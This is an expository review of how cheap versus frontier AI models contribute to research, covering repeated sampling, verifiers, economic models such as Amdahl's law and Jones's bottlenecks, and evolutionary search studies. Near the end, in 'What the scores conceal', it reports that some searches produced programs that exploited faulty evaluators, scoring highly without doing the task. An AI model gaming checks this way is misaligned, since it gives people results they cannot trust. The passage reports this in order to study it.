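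Extra attempts could even do harm. The models solved easy tasks within a few tries, so programs accepted later came increasingly from hard tasks, where more of the accepted programs were wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free.

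The size of the effect may not carry over to other work. Poor tests on a minority of the tasks caused much of it, and for some model families false acceptances rose slowly enough to justify many more attempts. A proof checker also removes the limit because it doesn't accept wrong proofs, so formal mathematics is unusually well suited to repeated attempts, provided somebody has stated the theorem correctly.

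A verifier can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems rejected solutions known to be correct. This usually does less damage, because a later attempt may still pass.

### Choosing without a test

When no test can check the attempts, a person or some other method has to choose among them. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and reward models, which are trained to score answers. On competition mathematics, the share of problems that Llama-3 8B solved in at least one attempt rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000, but the share solved using the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it can't find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts.

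Small models also have trouble recognising their own successes. In Suvarna and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-9B produced a working solution to 85.0% of the easier tasks within 32 attempts, but picked a working one as its best attempt for only 54.2%. On one of the harder tasks, it succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. When GLM-5.2 chose from the same attempts on the easier tasks, it picked a working solution for 64.6%, but it solved 72.8% with a single attempt of its own. A laboratory with access to GLM-5.2 would therefore have solved more of these tasks by giving them to it directly than by having it judge the small model's attempts. However, the judging models saw only a record of each attempt, and might have chosen better if they could have run their own tests.

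Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had more success with software bugs. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, fixed 67.0% of the bugs with one attempt and 79.0% with at least one of eight attempts. A system of critics and pairwise comparisons picked a correct fix for 76.4% of the bugs, capturing 78% of the gain available from the extra attempts. Qwen3.5-9B captured 28% of the available gain in the command-line test, although the tasks and methods were different.

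In their theory, a weak judge can still be useful if it makes many independent comparisons. Suppose it prefers the correct answer to a wrong one with probability 1/2 + σ. After r independent comparisons, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). With σ = 0.04, about 1,440 comparisons guarantee an error rate below 1%, and with σ = 0.09, about 285 do.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured average advantages of these two sizes for the same set of attempted fixes. The smaller came from a judge without extra information about the surrounding code, and the larger from a judge that had it. With that information, the judge also captured 40% of the available gain, up from 24%. One model's repeated judgments are unlikely to be independent, so giving the judge better evidence is probably a safer choice than collecting more votes.

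### The apple-picking model

So far, each attempt has had to solve a whole problem by itself. But much research consists of many separate improvements to one thing, such as changes that make an algorithm faster, and finding the same improvement a second time adds nothing. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes this kind of work. Cunningham and Shetty are at METR, which measures what AI agents can do.

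They picture the possible improvements as apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them. Agents are cheaper but can reach only a share λ. If a laboratory spends x_H on humans and x_A on agents, then

apples left = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here r_H and r_A are the rates at which a unit of spending on humans or agents finds apples within reach. The term with λ covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the other term covers the high apples, which only humans can pick. Agents working alone always leave at least a fraction 1 − λ of the apples unpicked. This is the same limit as in repeated sampling, with 1 − λ in place of π₀.

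To divide a budget, compare what the next small sum would achieve. Spent on agents, it picks apples at a rate of r_A times the low apples left. Spent on humans, it picks them at r_H times all the apples left. Agents are therefore the better buy at first if λ·r_A is greater than r_H. Their advantage shrinks as the low apples run out, and it disappears when spending on agents reaches

(1/r_A) · ln[ λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)·r_H) ]

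A budget up to this amount should go entirely to agents, and anything beyond it should go to humans.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as humans per unit of spending, so that λ = 0.6, r_A = 10 and r_H = 1. Spending should switch from agents to humans after about 0.26 units, when about 44% of the apples are left. The table shows the share left under three policies.

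| Budget | Humans only | Agents only | Agents first, then humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 77% | 44% | 44% |
| 1 | 37% | 40% | 21% |
| 3 | 5% | 40% | 3% |

Agents lead at first, but humans overtake them at a budget of about 0.92 units. Cunningham and Shetty propose using this crossing point to express an agent's ability as an amount of human work. They report roughly this pattern for humans and agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

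They also claim that even when one agent is as good as one human, two agents are not as good as two humans. In the example, agents pick as many apples with 0.26 units of spending as humans do with 0.81, and both leave 44% unpicked. Doubling the human work would reduce that share to 20%, but doubling the agents' work would reduce it only to 40%, because the second agent would mostly search branches the first had already cleared.

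Cunningham and Shetty estimate in their introduction that, as of March 2026, agents contribute about a week of professional work on real problems, but in a later passage they put it at around a month. They support the shorter figure in a footnote with one researcher's impression of one task, and they call the longer one a very loose reading of the evidence, so the post is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its scale.

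In the example, making agents ten times cheaper would lower the share left at the switch only from 44% to 40%, while enabling them to reach 80% of the apples instead of 60% would lower it to 22%. The same equations can describe a moderately capable system working with a frontier model that takes the human's place. The cheap system should then usually go first, and further cuts to its price would soon stop helping.

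### How realistic are the assumptions?

The post's best evidence for limited reach comes from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, with AI credited for helping on four. Two of the AI contributions saved around 1% each by making routine operations more efficient. Muon, a new training method from human researchers, saved 21%. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because Muon arrived in October 2024, when there was more time left to save. Cunningham and Shetty see a similar pattern in AI work on the Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions in mathematics.

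An agent's reach is fixed only until a better model arrives. Cunningham and Shetty expect each generation to clear another branch and then stall. In a second version of their model, the apples are improvements to AI itself, so picking them extends the next generation's reach:

λ (next generation) = β · max(0, apples picked so far − a minimum)

Progress can then continue without human help if β times the density of apples near the current reach is greater than 1. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and don't estimate β or the density.

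Because reach rises, a patient laboratory could leave the higher apples for next year's cheap agents. A laboratory racing a competitor could not.

The boundary between high and low apples is probably less sharp than the equation assumes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that success rates across problems decline gradually towards zero. If research problems are similar, agents will find improvements ever more slowly but won't stop at a fixed height. This matters little in practice if the next improvement would take a million attempts, but it could matter a lot if it would take a hundred.

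The equation also treats the search as undirected, so finding one apple gives no clue to where the others are. Human researchers learn from earlier results, and Cunningham and Shetty say it isn't clear how much this would change their conclusions. An unfinished essay by Cunningham in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* suggests the answer depends on the structure of the problem.

In what he calls a random landscape, such as the search for new viruses or planets, one trial doesn't help predict the next, so only the number of trials matters. In a rugged landscape, similar designs give similar results, and a fairly simple rule is enough to choose the next trial. In a regular landscape, such as protein folding, a hidden pattern connects distant results, so a more intelligent searcher can use everything found so far to make a better guess.

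If Cunningham is right, weaker systems can replace stronger ones in random and rugged landscapes, where the cost of testing usually limits progress anyway. Frontier models should have their largest advantage in regular landscapes. But researchers often don't know which kind they face. Cunningham gives plant breeding by picking the best plants from each crop as an example of a random landscape. Breeders can now predict yields partly from DNA, so a problem that looked random turned out to have a pattern. Many cheap trials can supply the data needed to find such a pattern, but somebody still has to notice it.

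The tree in the model also never grows new apples, so one discovery can't make others possible. In the training contest, however, somebody borrowed a design from computer vision in November 2024 and saved 8%, and later records built on it. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries create new opportunities for agents and that their model leaves this out.

Discoveries that add new low apples would favour the cheap agents. Suppose that, after the switch to humans in the example, a discovery adds a tenth as many apples as the original tree held, 60% of them low. For the same spending, agents would at first pick apples almost twice as fast as humans, so agents should get another 0.08 units of spending before the humans resume. If such discoveries were frequent, a laboratory would keep returning to its cheap agents, and the amount of useful work for them would depend on how often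 the stronger researchers found something new.

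## How much of research is routine, and what does automating it achieve?

A laboratory that gives its routine work, such as coding and running standard experiments, to cheap agents still has to wait for the researchers who do the rest. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the same limit in parallel computing, where extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on many processors at once. If AI does a share f of the work S times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law gives

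speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

In a 100-day project with 90 routine days, AI could make the project at most ten times faster by automating the routine work, because the other ten days would remain even if that work took no time. If AI did the routine work ten times faster, the project would take 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3 times.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI works ten times faster | AI works infinitely fast |
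|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

When AI covers 40% of the work, doing that share infinitely fast is barely better than doing it ten times faster, and much larger gains require AI to cover more of the work. At 99% coverage, the AI's quality and speed matter a great deal.

### A century of biology in ten years

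*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies this law to Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). Liang supposes that roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine, such as running assays and screening compounds, and that the other 10% is a chain of insights, each dependent on understanding the results of the one before. Extra agents can't shorten the chain, so science can go at most about ten times faster. Liang thinks this is why Amodei forecasts 5 to 10 years rather than 5 to 10 months.

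The tenfold ceiling fits Amodei's forecast only loosely. Science would become ten times faster only if the routine work took no time. Liang calls a tenfold speed-up of that work plausible, but this would make science only 5.3 times faster, so a century of progress would take 19 years. Amodei's forecast ranges from fifty years of progress in ten, a speed-up of 5, to a hundred years in five, a speed-up of 20. Any routine share between 80% and 95% would give a ceiling within that range.

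Lockwood, in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, quotes Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Amodei observed that very few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and took this as a sign of skill. If he is right, a supply of geniuses would speed up the insights themselves, which Liang's calculation holds fixed.

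Liang accepts that faster thinking would help where extra agents don't. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of serial insight in a few days. The bottom of the range Amodei imagined is a tenfold speedup. If insight went that much faster and routine work took no time, science would go 100 times faster, and a century of biology would take one year. Amodei is very sceptical of that pace, so he must expect something besides thinking to slow biology down.

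Physical experiments are the obvious candidate. Liang's model covers only mental effort, not the time that laboratory work and clinical trials take. But his 90% includes running assays, and using an AI to run them doesn't make the cells grow faster.

### Routine work still needs checking

Most of Liang's paper is about how much human effort remains when agents do the work. He treats a project as a long series of decisions. A person has to specify the novel ones, check the agent's output and correct its mistakes. Liang simulated several agents. His unit of effort is the amount a person working without AI puts into each decision.

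On a simulated project where 30% of decisions are novel, an agent that gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right leaves the person with 0.84 units of effort per decision. A better agent, which gets 99% and 70% right and catches 80% of its own mistakes, reduces that to 0.36 units. The weaker agent leaves the person with about as little effort (0.38 units) only when 10% of decisions are novel. When 80% are novel, it leaves 1.99 units, which is more effort than working alone.

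Liang chose these success rates himself, so the simulations illustrate his assumptions rather than test them. They show how a stronger model could recoup its cost on mostly routine projects by making fewer mistakes that somebody has to find. Reliability matters most in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, and at 95% per step it almost never does. A good verifier reduces the stronger model's advantage, because a weaker agent can then find its own errors and try again.

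### Nobody has measured the routine share

No published study appears to have measured how much of research must stay serial or human. Writers who apply Amdahl's law mostly choose an illustrative figure for the share that can be sped up. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that literature review and hypothesis generation take 5% of a project's time, so making them 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, assumes that 40% of the work becomes 90 times faster, which makes the whole about 1.65 times as fast. With Liang's 90%, the whole could become at most ten times as fast.

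These figures differ partly because they include different work. Blekhman's 5% covers reading and thinking of hypotheses, while Liang's 90% also covers laboratory work. So much of the disagreement is about whether AI will speed up experiments, which better reasoning alone won't settle.

Timesheets wouldn't establish the routine share either, because people may spend much longer on a task than it needs. A professor who spends ten hours a week in meetings might manage with two. The share also changes over time. Liang concedes that novel work becomes routine as agents gain experience and new tools appear, so a ceiling of ten might later rise to twenty.

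It may not be possible to separate the routine part of research cleanly from the rest. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, DeBardeleben (2026) points out that scientists running an experiment constantly have to judge whether an instrument is working normally, whether a specimen is representative and whether an odd reading deserves attention. If these judgments are scattered throughout the routine work, a laboratory can't automate that work without also automating some of the judgment.

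The nearest thing to a measurement comes from AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) cites PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system tested completed 21% of them. That result is from early 2025, and current models would presumably do much better. The test also leaves out choosing what to study, because the research had already been done.

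### Jones's three quantities

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a project keeps its own pace whatever happens elsewhere. A real laboratory can do better, because money it saves on automated tasks can pay for more of the others. Jones built a model in which a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines in the best possible way. Three quantities determine what AI adds:

- γ is the share of research tasks that machines do.
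- M is how productive machines are at those tasks.
- θ is the strength of bottlenecks, or how badly a shortfall in one task holds back the rest.

If θ were 1, doing enough of one task could fully make up for not doing another. If θ is zero or below, complete failure at any task stops the whole project. The more negative θ is, the more the slowest task limits overall progress. This is a graded version of Mastroianni's weak-link problem.

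Let Z be the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival from a particular cancer. Its growth rate is

growth = ζ · Z^(φ−1) · D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here D is the research budget, μ the price of machines, w the researchers' wage and H their productivity. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ determines whether progress becomes easier or harder as it accumulates. The bracket combines the cost of a unit of machine work, μ/M, with the cost of a unit of human work, w/H.

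As an illustration, suppose both costs start at 1 and θ = −1, so b = 1/2. If machines become infinitely productive at half of the tasks, progress is 1/0.5² = 4 times as fast. If they become only ten times as productive but do 90% of the tasks, progress speeds up even more, to 1/(0.9/√10 + 0.1)², or about 6.8 times its original rate.

That ranking depends on θ:

| Strength of bottlenecks | Infinite productivity on 50% of tasks | Tenfold productivity on 90% of tasks |
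|---|---|---|
| θ = −1/2 | 8 | 7.2 |
| θ = −1 | 4 | 6.8 |
| θ → −∞ (Amdahl's law) | 2 | 5.3 |

Infinite productivity on half the tasks frees half the budget, so the laboratory can double its spending on human work, however strong the bottlenecks are. With θ = −1, progress doubles again because abundant machine work partly makes up for scarce human work. As θ falls towards minus infinity, b approaches 1, the second gain disappears and the equation becomes Amdahl's formula. Jones equates Amdahl's law with θ = −1, which is correct if spending on each task stays fixed. If the laboratory can move money between tasks, θ = −1 gives considerably more progress than Amdahl's law.

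When θ is above about −0.54, bottlenecks are weak enough that brilliance at half of the tasks is more valuable than tenfold productivity at nearly all of them.

### Cheap systems and strong ones in the same equation

Machine productivity and price enter the equation only as the ratio μ/M, so making a system ten times cheaper has the same effect as making it ten times more productive. A frontier model's distinctive contribution is to do tasks that cheaper systems can't, which raises γ.

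Suppose, with θ = −1 and made-up numbers, that a frontier model can do 90% of tasks at a tenth of the human cost, and a moderately capable system can do 70% of them at a hundredth. Progress is 6.8 times as fast with the frontier model alone and 7.3 times as fast with the cheaper system alone. It is about 18 times as fast if a laboratory gives each task to the cheapest system able to do it. Even if the cheaper system were free, progress with it alone would be only 11 times as fast. The division of labour is the same in the apple-picking model, where cheap agents do everything within their reach.

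This assumes a system either can or can't do a task, but a system that usually fails may still succeed over repeated attempts if a verifier can identify the success.

### Jones's own calibrations

In the research budget data Jones uses, about a third of spending goes on things other than labour. With θ = −1, infinite productivity in the tasks that third pays for would make progress 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI did only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite intelligence would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

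The gains become much larger when AI also takes over work that people now do. If infinitely productive machines did a quarter of current human research tasks, progress would be 4 times as fast, and if they did 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold. With θ = −1, this requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. Machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as now if they did 60% of those tasks, and about ten times as productive if they did 80%.

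Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would fall short of tenfold progress if more than half of human research tasks couldn't be done on a computer. Such multiples also describe only the initial speedup, which shrinks as progress accumulates if later discoveries are harder to find.

The calibrations rely heavily on θ = −1. In 2019, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they inferred it from differences between the people on research teams, and combinations of people and AI may behave differently.

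Jones also observes that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much. This is good evidence that bottlenecks exist but poor evidence of how strong they are. If such calculations made up 5% of the tasks in the simple illustration, making them instantaneous would speed up progress by 11% with θ = −1 and by 17% with θ = −1/2, a difference too small to detect in the history of economics.

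### Thinking and experiments

Jones expects enormous gains in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics and software design, and modest gains where experiments take up much of it, such as drug development and particle physics. DeBardeleben describes a case that fits the first prediction. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks in which every point has a limited number of links and any two points are only a few steps apart. A computer can both search for these networks and check them. The table's log lists 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, covering 80 of the 126 entries. The log of older records is incomplete, and the timing doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

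In experimental fields, reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. DeBardeleben expects cheap reasoning to make laboratory time, telescope time and trustworthy evidence the scarce resources. He grants the objection that capable agents would also make it cheaper to choose between hypotheses and check results, but says this holds only until somebody needs new data.

Even so, intelligence can reduce the amount of data a project needs. DeBardeleben notes that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach the laboratory. If the ten days that AI can't speed up in the 100-day project were all spent on experiments, a researcher who chose experiments well enough to need only five days would raise the maximum speedup from tenfold to twentyfold. The Amdahl's law calculation holds those ten days fixed, so it probably understates the value of research taste, and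 of frontier models if they have more of it.

### Where should scarce genius go?

Jones's model measures how much work machines do, but a weaker worker may be unable to answer some questions at all. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb build their model in *Genius on Demand* (2025) around this limit. They place questions along a line with one known answer in the middle. Nearby questions tend to have similar answers, and uncertainty about an answer grows in proportion to its distance d from the known one.

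Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer. At a distance d from that answer, their work is worth 1 − d/q, up to a distance q beyond which a guess is too unreliable to act on. Geniuses work out the exact answer to any question, but the cost rises with the square of the distance, so their work is worth 1 − ηd², where η is a cost factor. AI geniuses do the same, with a cost factor at least as high as the human one. The table gives these values for q = 0.25, with η = 2 for human geniuses and 3 for AI geniuses.

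| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When geniuses are scarce, a manager should send them where they add most to what routine workers could achieve. In this example, that distance is 0.25, where routine work stops being useful. At shorter distances routine workers can do part of the job anyway, and at longer ones genius costs more. If that cost rises steeply enough, the best distance is slightly below 0.25. By this reasoning, a laboratory with limited access to a frontier model would use it on problems just beyond what its ordinary systems can solve, and leave the most remote ones for later.

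Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses. In the short run, managers leave routine workers where they are. AI takes over questions at middle distances and those that nobody had the capacity to answer before, while human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, managers reassign everyone, and AI replaces all routine workers if its cost factor is at most 1/q². That limit is 16 here, so AI could displace all routine work even if it were eight times as costly as human genius.

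This result depends on AI genius having no price apart from the cost of distance. Moderately capable AI systems fit the description of routine workers quite well, and they are far cheaper to run than frontier models. If an AI genius's answer cost 0.4 more than a routine one, whatever the question, routine workers would keep every question within about 0.11 of the known answer, or 44% of their original range. A realistic price gap would therefore leave plenty of work for weaker systems in the model.

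In the model, a genius's answer is also used once and then forgotten. In real science, a published answer becomes a new known point, and routine workers can then answer the questions around it. This would be a reason to send scarce geniuses further from what is already known, where each answer brings more new questions within reach of routine workers. It would also make routine workers and geniuses more valuable to each other.

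### Turning problems into tasks

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on *Genius on Demand*, the economist Garicano (2025) asks what remains scarce once AI is plentiful. As long as computation is scarcer than worthwhile problems, people stay useful because their work saves computation. When computation is plentiful and AI can work without people, problems become scarce, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs. But if each job still needs a person for judgment, accountability or a physical act, human time is the bottleneck. Garicano gives the example of radiologists, who are in greater demand than ever even though AI models beat some of them on benchmarks years ago.

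His main addition is a "packaging cost", the cost of turning a messy need into a task an AI can attempt. It covers specifying the job, supplying the data and verifying the result. If the AI solves a packaged problem with probability z and a solution is worth 1, packaging is worthwhile only when it costs less than z.

Garicano is writing about employment, but the condition applies well to research. Posing a precise question and building a verifier can take more effort than running the model, and the laboratory has to do this work whichever model it uses. If this preparation costs half of what a solution is worth, a problem is worth preparing for a model that solves it 60% of the time but not for one that solves it 40% of the time. Repeated attempts can raise the weaker model's chances, though, and they cost little once somebody has built a good verifier.

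### Can insight be divided into tasks?

Liang assumes that the work of reaching insights can't be divided among many systems, because each breakthrough depends on the last. If so, many moderately capable systems can do all the other work in research but can't produce insights any faster.

Jones treats having an idea as one or more research tasks that AI can take over like any other. In the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), the transcript of a talk he gave that April, he compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors and deciding which to open. Human experts know only a short stretch of the corridor, while AI models have read about all of it. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were previously known. But Jones adds that a new idea is often the beginning of research, and much other work must follow before anyone can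 use it.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that each question goes to one worker, who either can answer it or can't. Routine workers never pool partial answers, so a thousand of them make no progress on a question that is beyond their range. In a later paper in *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide discovery into stages and find AI more helpful with design than with posing questions. They also assume a limit on automation, because they treat human judgment as indispensable for abductive inference, which means forming an explanation for a surprising observation.

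Each of these models assumes something about insight that has not been tested within the model, and human experience doesn't clearly show whether the assumptions are right. Liang cites an argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if adding researchers could produce insight, AI companies would already have moved thousands of them onto their hardest problems. But good researchers are scarce and large teams are hard to coordinate, so companies might not do this even if it helped. Copies of an AI model are much easier to obtain, and laboratories can now test directly whether they can combine partial insights.

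## Which AI systems made the recent discoveries?

Both frontier models and much cheaper ones contributed to discoveries in 2025 and 2026. A list of those discoveries can't show which kind of model was necessary, because a laboratory with access to a frontier model will often use it even where a cheaper one would do. The best evidence comes from experiments that repeat a search with a different model and keep the method the same.

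Most of these experiments use evolutionary search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made well known in 2025. A person supplies a simple working program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program. A language model proposes changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve originally used the small Gemini 2.0 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro, and typically needed thousands of proposals per problem.

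The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best comparable method had needed 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. People still chose the problems, and the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of those that led to new mathematical results and advised on how to state them.

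### The same search with a different model

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compared two models inside AlphaEvolve on an autocorrelation inequality, which concerns (roughly) how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. The smaller model cost about a fifteenth as much as the stronger one per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. It needed about twice as many calls, so it was about seven to fifteen times cheaper overall if the calls were of similar length. Running the smaller model many times was the cheapest way to beat the best published bound, at a total cost of a few dollars.

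On Nikodym sets, a harder problem in geometry, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions. That could be a serious loss, because one of AlphaEvolve's constructions for this problem inspired Tao, a co-author of the study, to write a new paper. Georgiev and colleagues also found that as problems get harder, the small model tends to need even more calls relative to the strong one. At their prices, the strong model becomes cheaper overall once the small one needs 15 to 30 times as many calls, or sooner if scoring each candidate is expensive.

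Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheaper model occasionally. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheaper model's ideas were worse on average but added variety.

The AlphaEvolve team had earlier tried a version with only a small model on matrix multiplication. According to the *AlphaEvolve* white paper, it did significantly worse than the full system, which mixed small and large models. The team averaged three runs per setting and did not test whether the small model would catch up if given a larger budget.

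FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, is the better example of many samples making up for weaker models. It found new mathematical constructions with small models, and larger ones didn't improve its results. It needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. But FunSearch could only evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite programs of several hundred lines. Stronger models seem to have become useful when the programs became longer.

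*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind and tests it with several models on circle packing, where the aim is to fit circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all beat AlphaEvolve's published result within the default budget. The much smaller gpt-oss-20B needed 50 extra rounds to beat it.

### Models that learn during the search

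AlphaEvolve never changes its model. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead kept training a model on the one problem it was trying to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, rewards the best result rather than the average one, since a discovery needs only a single success. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model well below the frontier, and gave it 25,600 attempts at each problem, which cost about $500, or two cents per attempt.

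With this budget, the model improved the best known bound on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which concerns how evenly the differences between two sets of whole numbers can be spread. The human record was 0.380927, AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. The model also wrote code for a standard calculation that, on one type of graphics card, ran about twice as fast as the best human entry in a competition. Experts or competition organisers reviewed the solutions.

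A later paper, *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), compares these results with those of a model with only 8 billion parameters. It also adds a method that updates a memory during the search but leaves the model unchanged.

| Model | Method | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) |
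|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | training during the search | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
| gpt-oss-120b | no training | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| gpt-oss-120b | training during the search | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| gpt-oss-120b | evolving memory | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

With the same training method, the larger model did better on all three problems, and only the larger one beat the human record for minimum overlap. But the smaller model with training beat the larger one without it on two of the three. On minimum overlap, adding training to the larger model improved the bound by 0.000069, about as much as the 0.000056 gained by replacing the smaller model with one fifteen times its size. The comparison included no frontier model, so it doesn't show how much better one would have done.

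The small model, Qwen3-8B, got its best result on circle packing. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), it matched TTT-Discover's published record for packing 26 circles. This took no more than 384 attempts and about 32 hours on one graphics card. On minimum overlap, the same set-up stopped at about 0.382, which is far from the record by that problem's standards.

All these records are numerical improvements on problems that already had a good score, and some are tiny. The best minimum overlap bound in the table is less than 0.02% below the human record. Mathematicians can value such improvements, but they are the kind of advance that accumulates in small steps.

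### Cheap models for most of the work

A search can also use different models for different proposals. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) used small models for at least 90% of its proposals, which were local changes to existing programs. Occasionally, it showed a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, several very different programs and prompted it to write one that resembled none of them. Even Gemini 3 Flash was cheaper than the frontier models used in earlier published runs.

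LEVI beat the runs with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro on six of seven computer-systems tasks, such as planning data transfers between clouds. It cost $4.50 on most tasks, compared with $15 to $30 for those runs. LEVI also used a different search method, so the comparison doesn't show that its weaker models were just as good.

Tanveer also removed the stronger model and kept the rest of the method, with a budget of 50 cents per run. On transaction scheduling, which puts database operations in an efficient order, the small model alone did slightly better, scoring 67.4 against the mixed system's 64.7. All the good programs for this task belonged to one family, so small improvements were enough. On a task that spreads work across processors, the small model got stuck at 57.2 in all three runs, while the mixed system averaged 63.9 by finding kinds of program that the small model never produced.

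This is close to the apple-picking model, with the small model clearing the low branches and the stronger one occasionally reaching a new branch. The stronger model made only about a tenth of the proposals, but the search stalled without it. Tanveer worked alone and tested three runs per setting on three tasks, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

### What the scores conceal

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, tested whether evolutionary search adds much to repeated independent attempts. They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks with GPT-5 mini and compared them with independent attempts by the same model. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt because the prompt had to include earlier programs. With equal token budgets, the evolutionary methods outperformed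 independent attempts by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons.

The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Evolution beat independent sampling there by 23% to 28%, apparently because improving a good arrangement kept producing better ones. The comparison stopped while evolution was still improving and independent sampling had mostly levelled off, so evolution's advantage would probably be larger in longer runs.

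Oved and colleagues also found that some evaluators accepted programs that hadn't done the task. The winning entry for transaction scheduling scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of the 300 transactions. After the researchers removed such programs, evolution's advantage on that task fell to 2–4%. A long search is good at finding these loopholes because a single program that exploits one can spread through the whole population.

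Oved and colleagues found faulty evaluators for three of LEVI's tasks. LEVI's score for transaction scheduling was only 3% above the previous best, so it doesn't look like the result of the exploit that produced a fivefold gain. Its 7% saving on cloud transfers is harder to judge, because a different loophole on that task produced gains of a similar size.

Circle packing avoids this problem, because a program can easily check that no circles overlap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records in a public table of packings, found for $28 and confirmed by a separate check that allowed no overlap. The problem had a short description and a two-minute test. When the same approach was tried on mixed-integer programming, a harder kind of optimisation, 75% of the programs the model wrote failed.

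In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used such a search for ordinary engineering work. For this project, called autoresearch, he had an agent improve the training of a small language model. Each trial took about five minutes on one processor, and the agent kept a change if the trained model made better predictions. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20. Together these cut the time needed to reach the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by about 11%.

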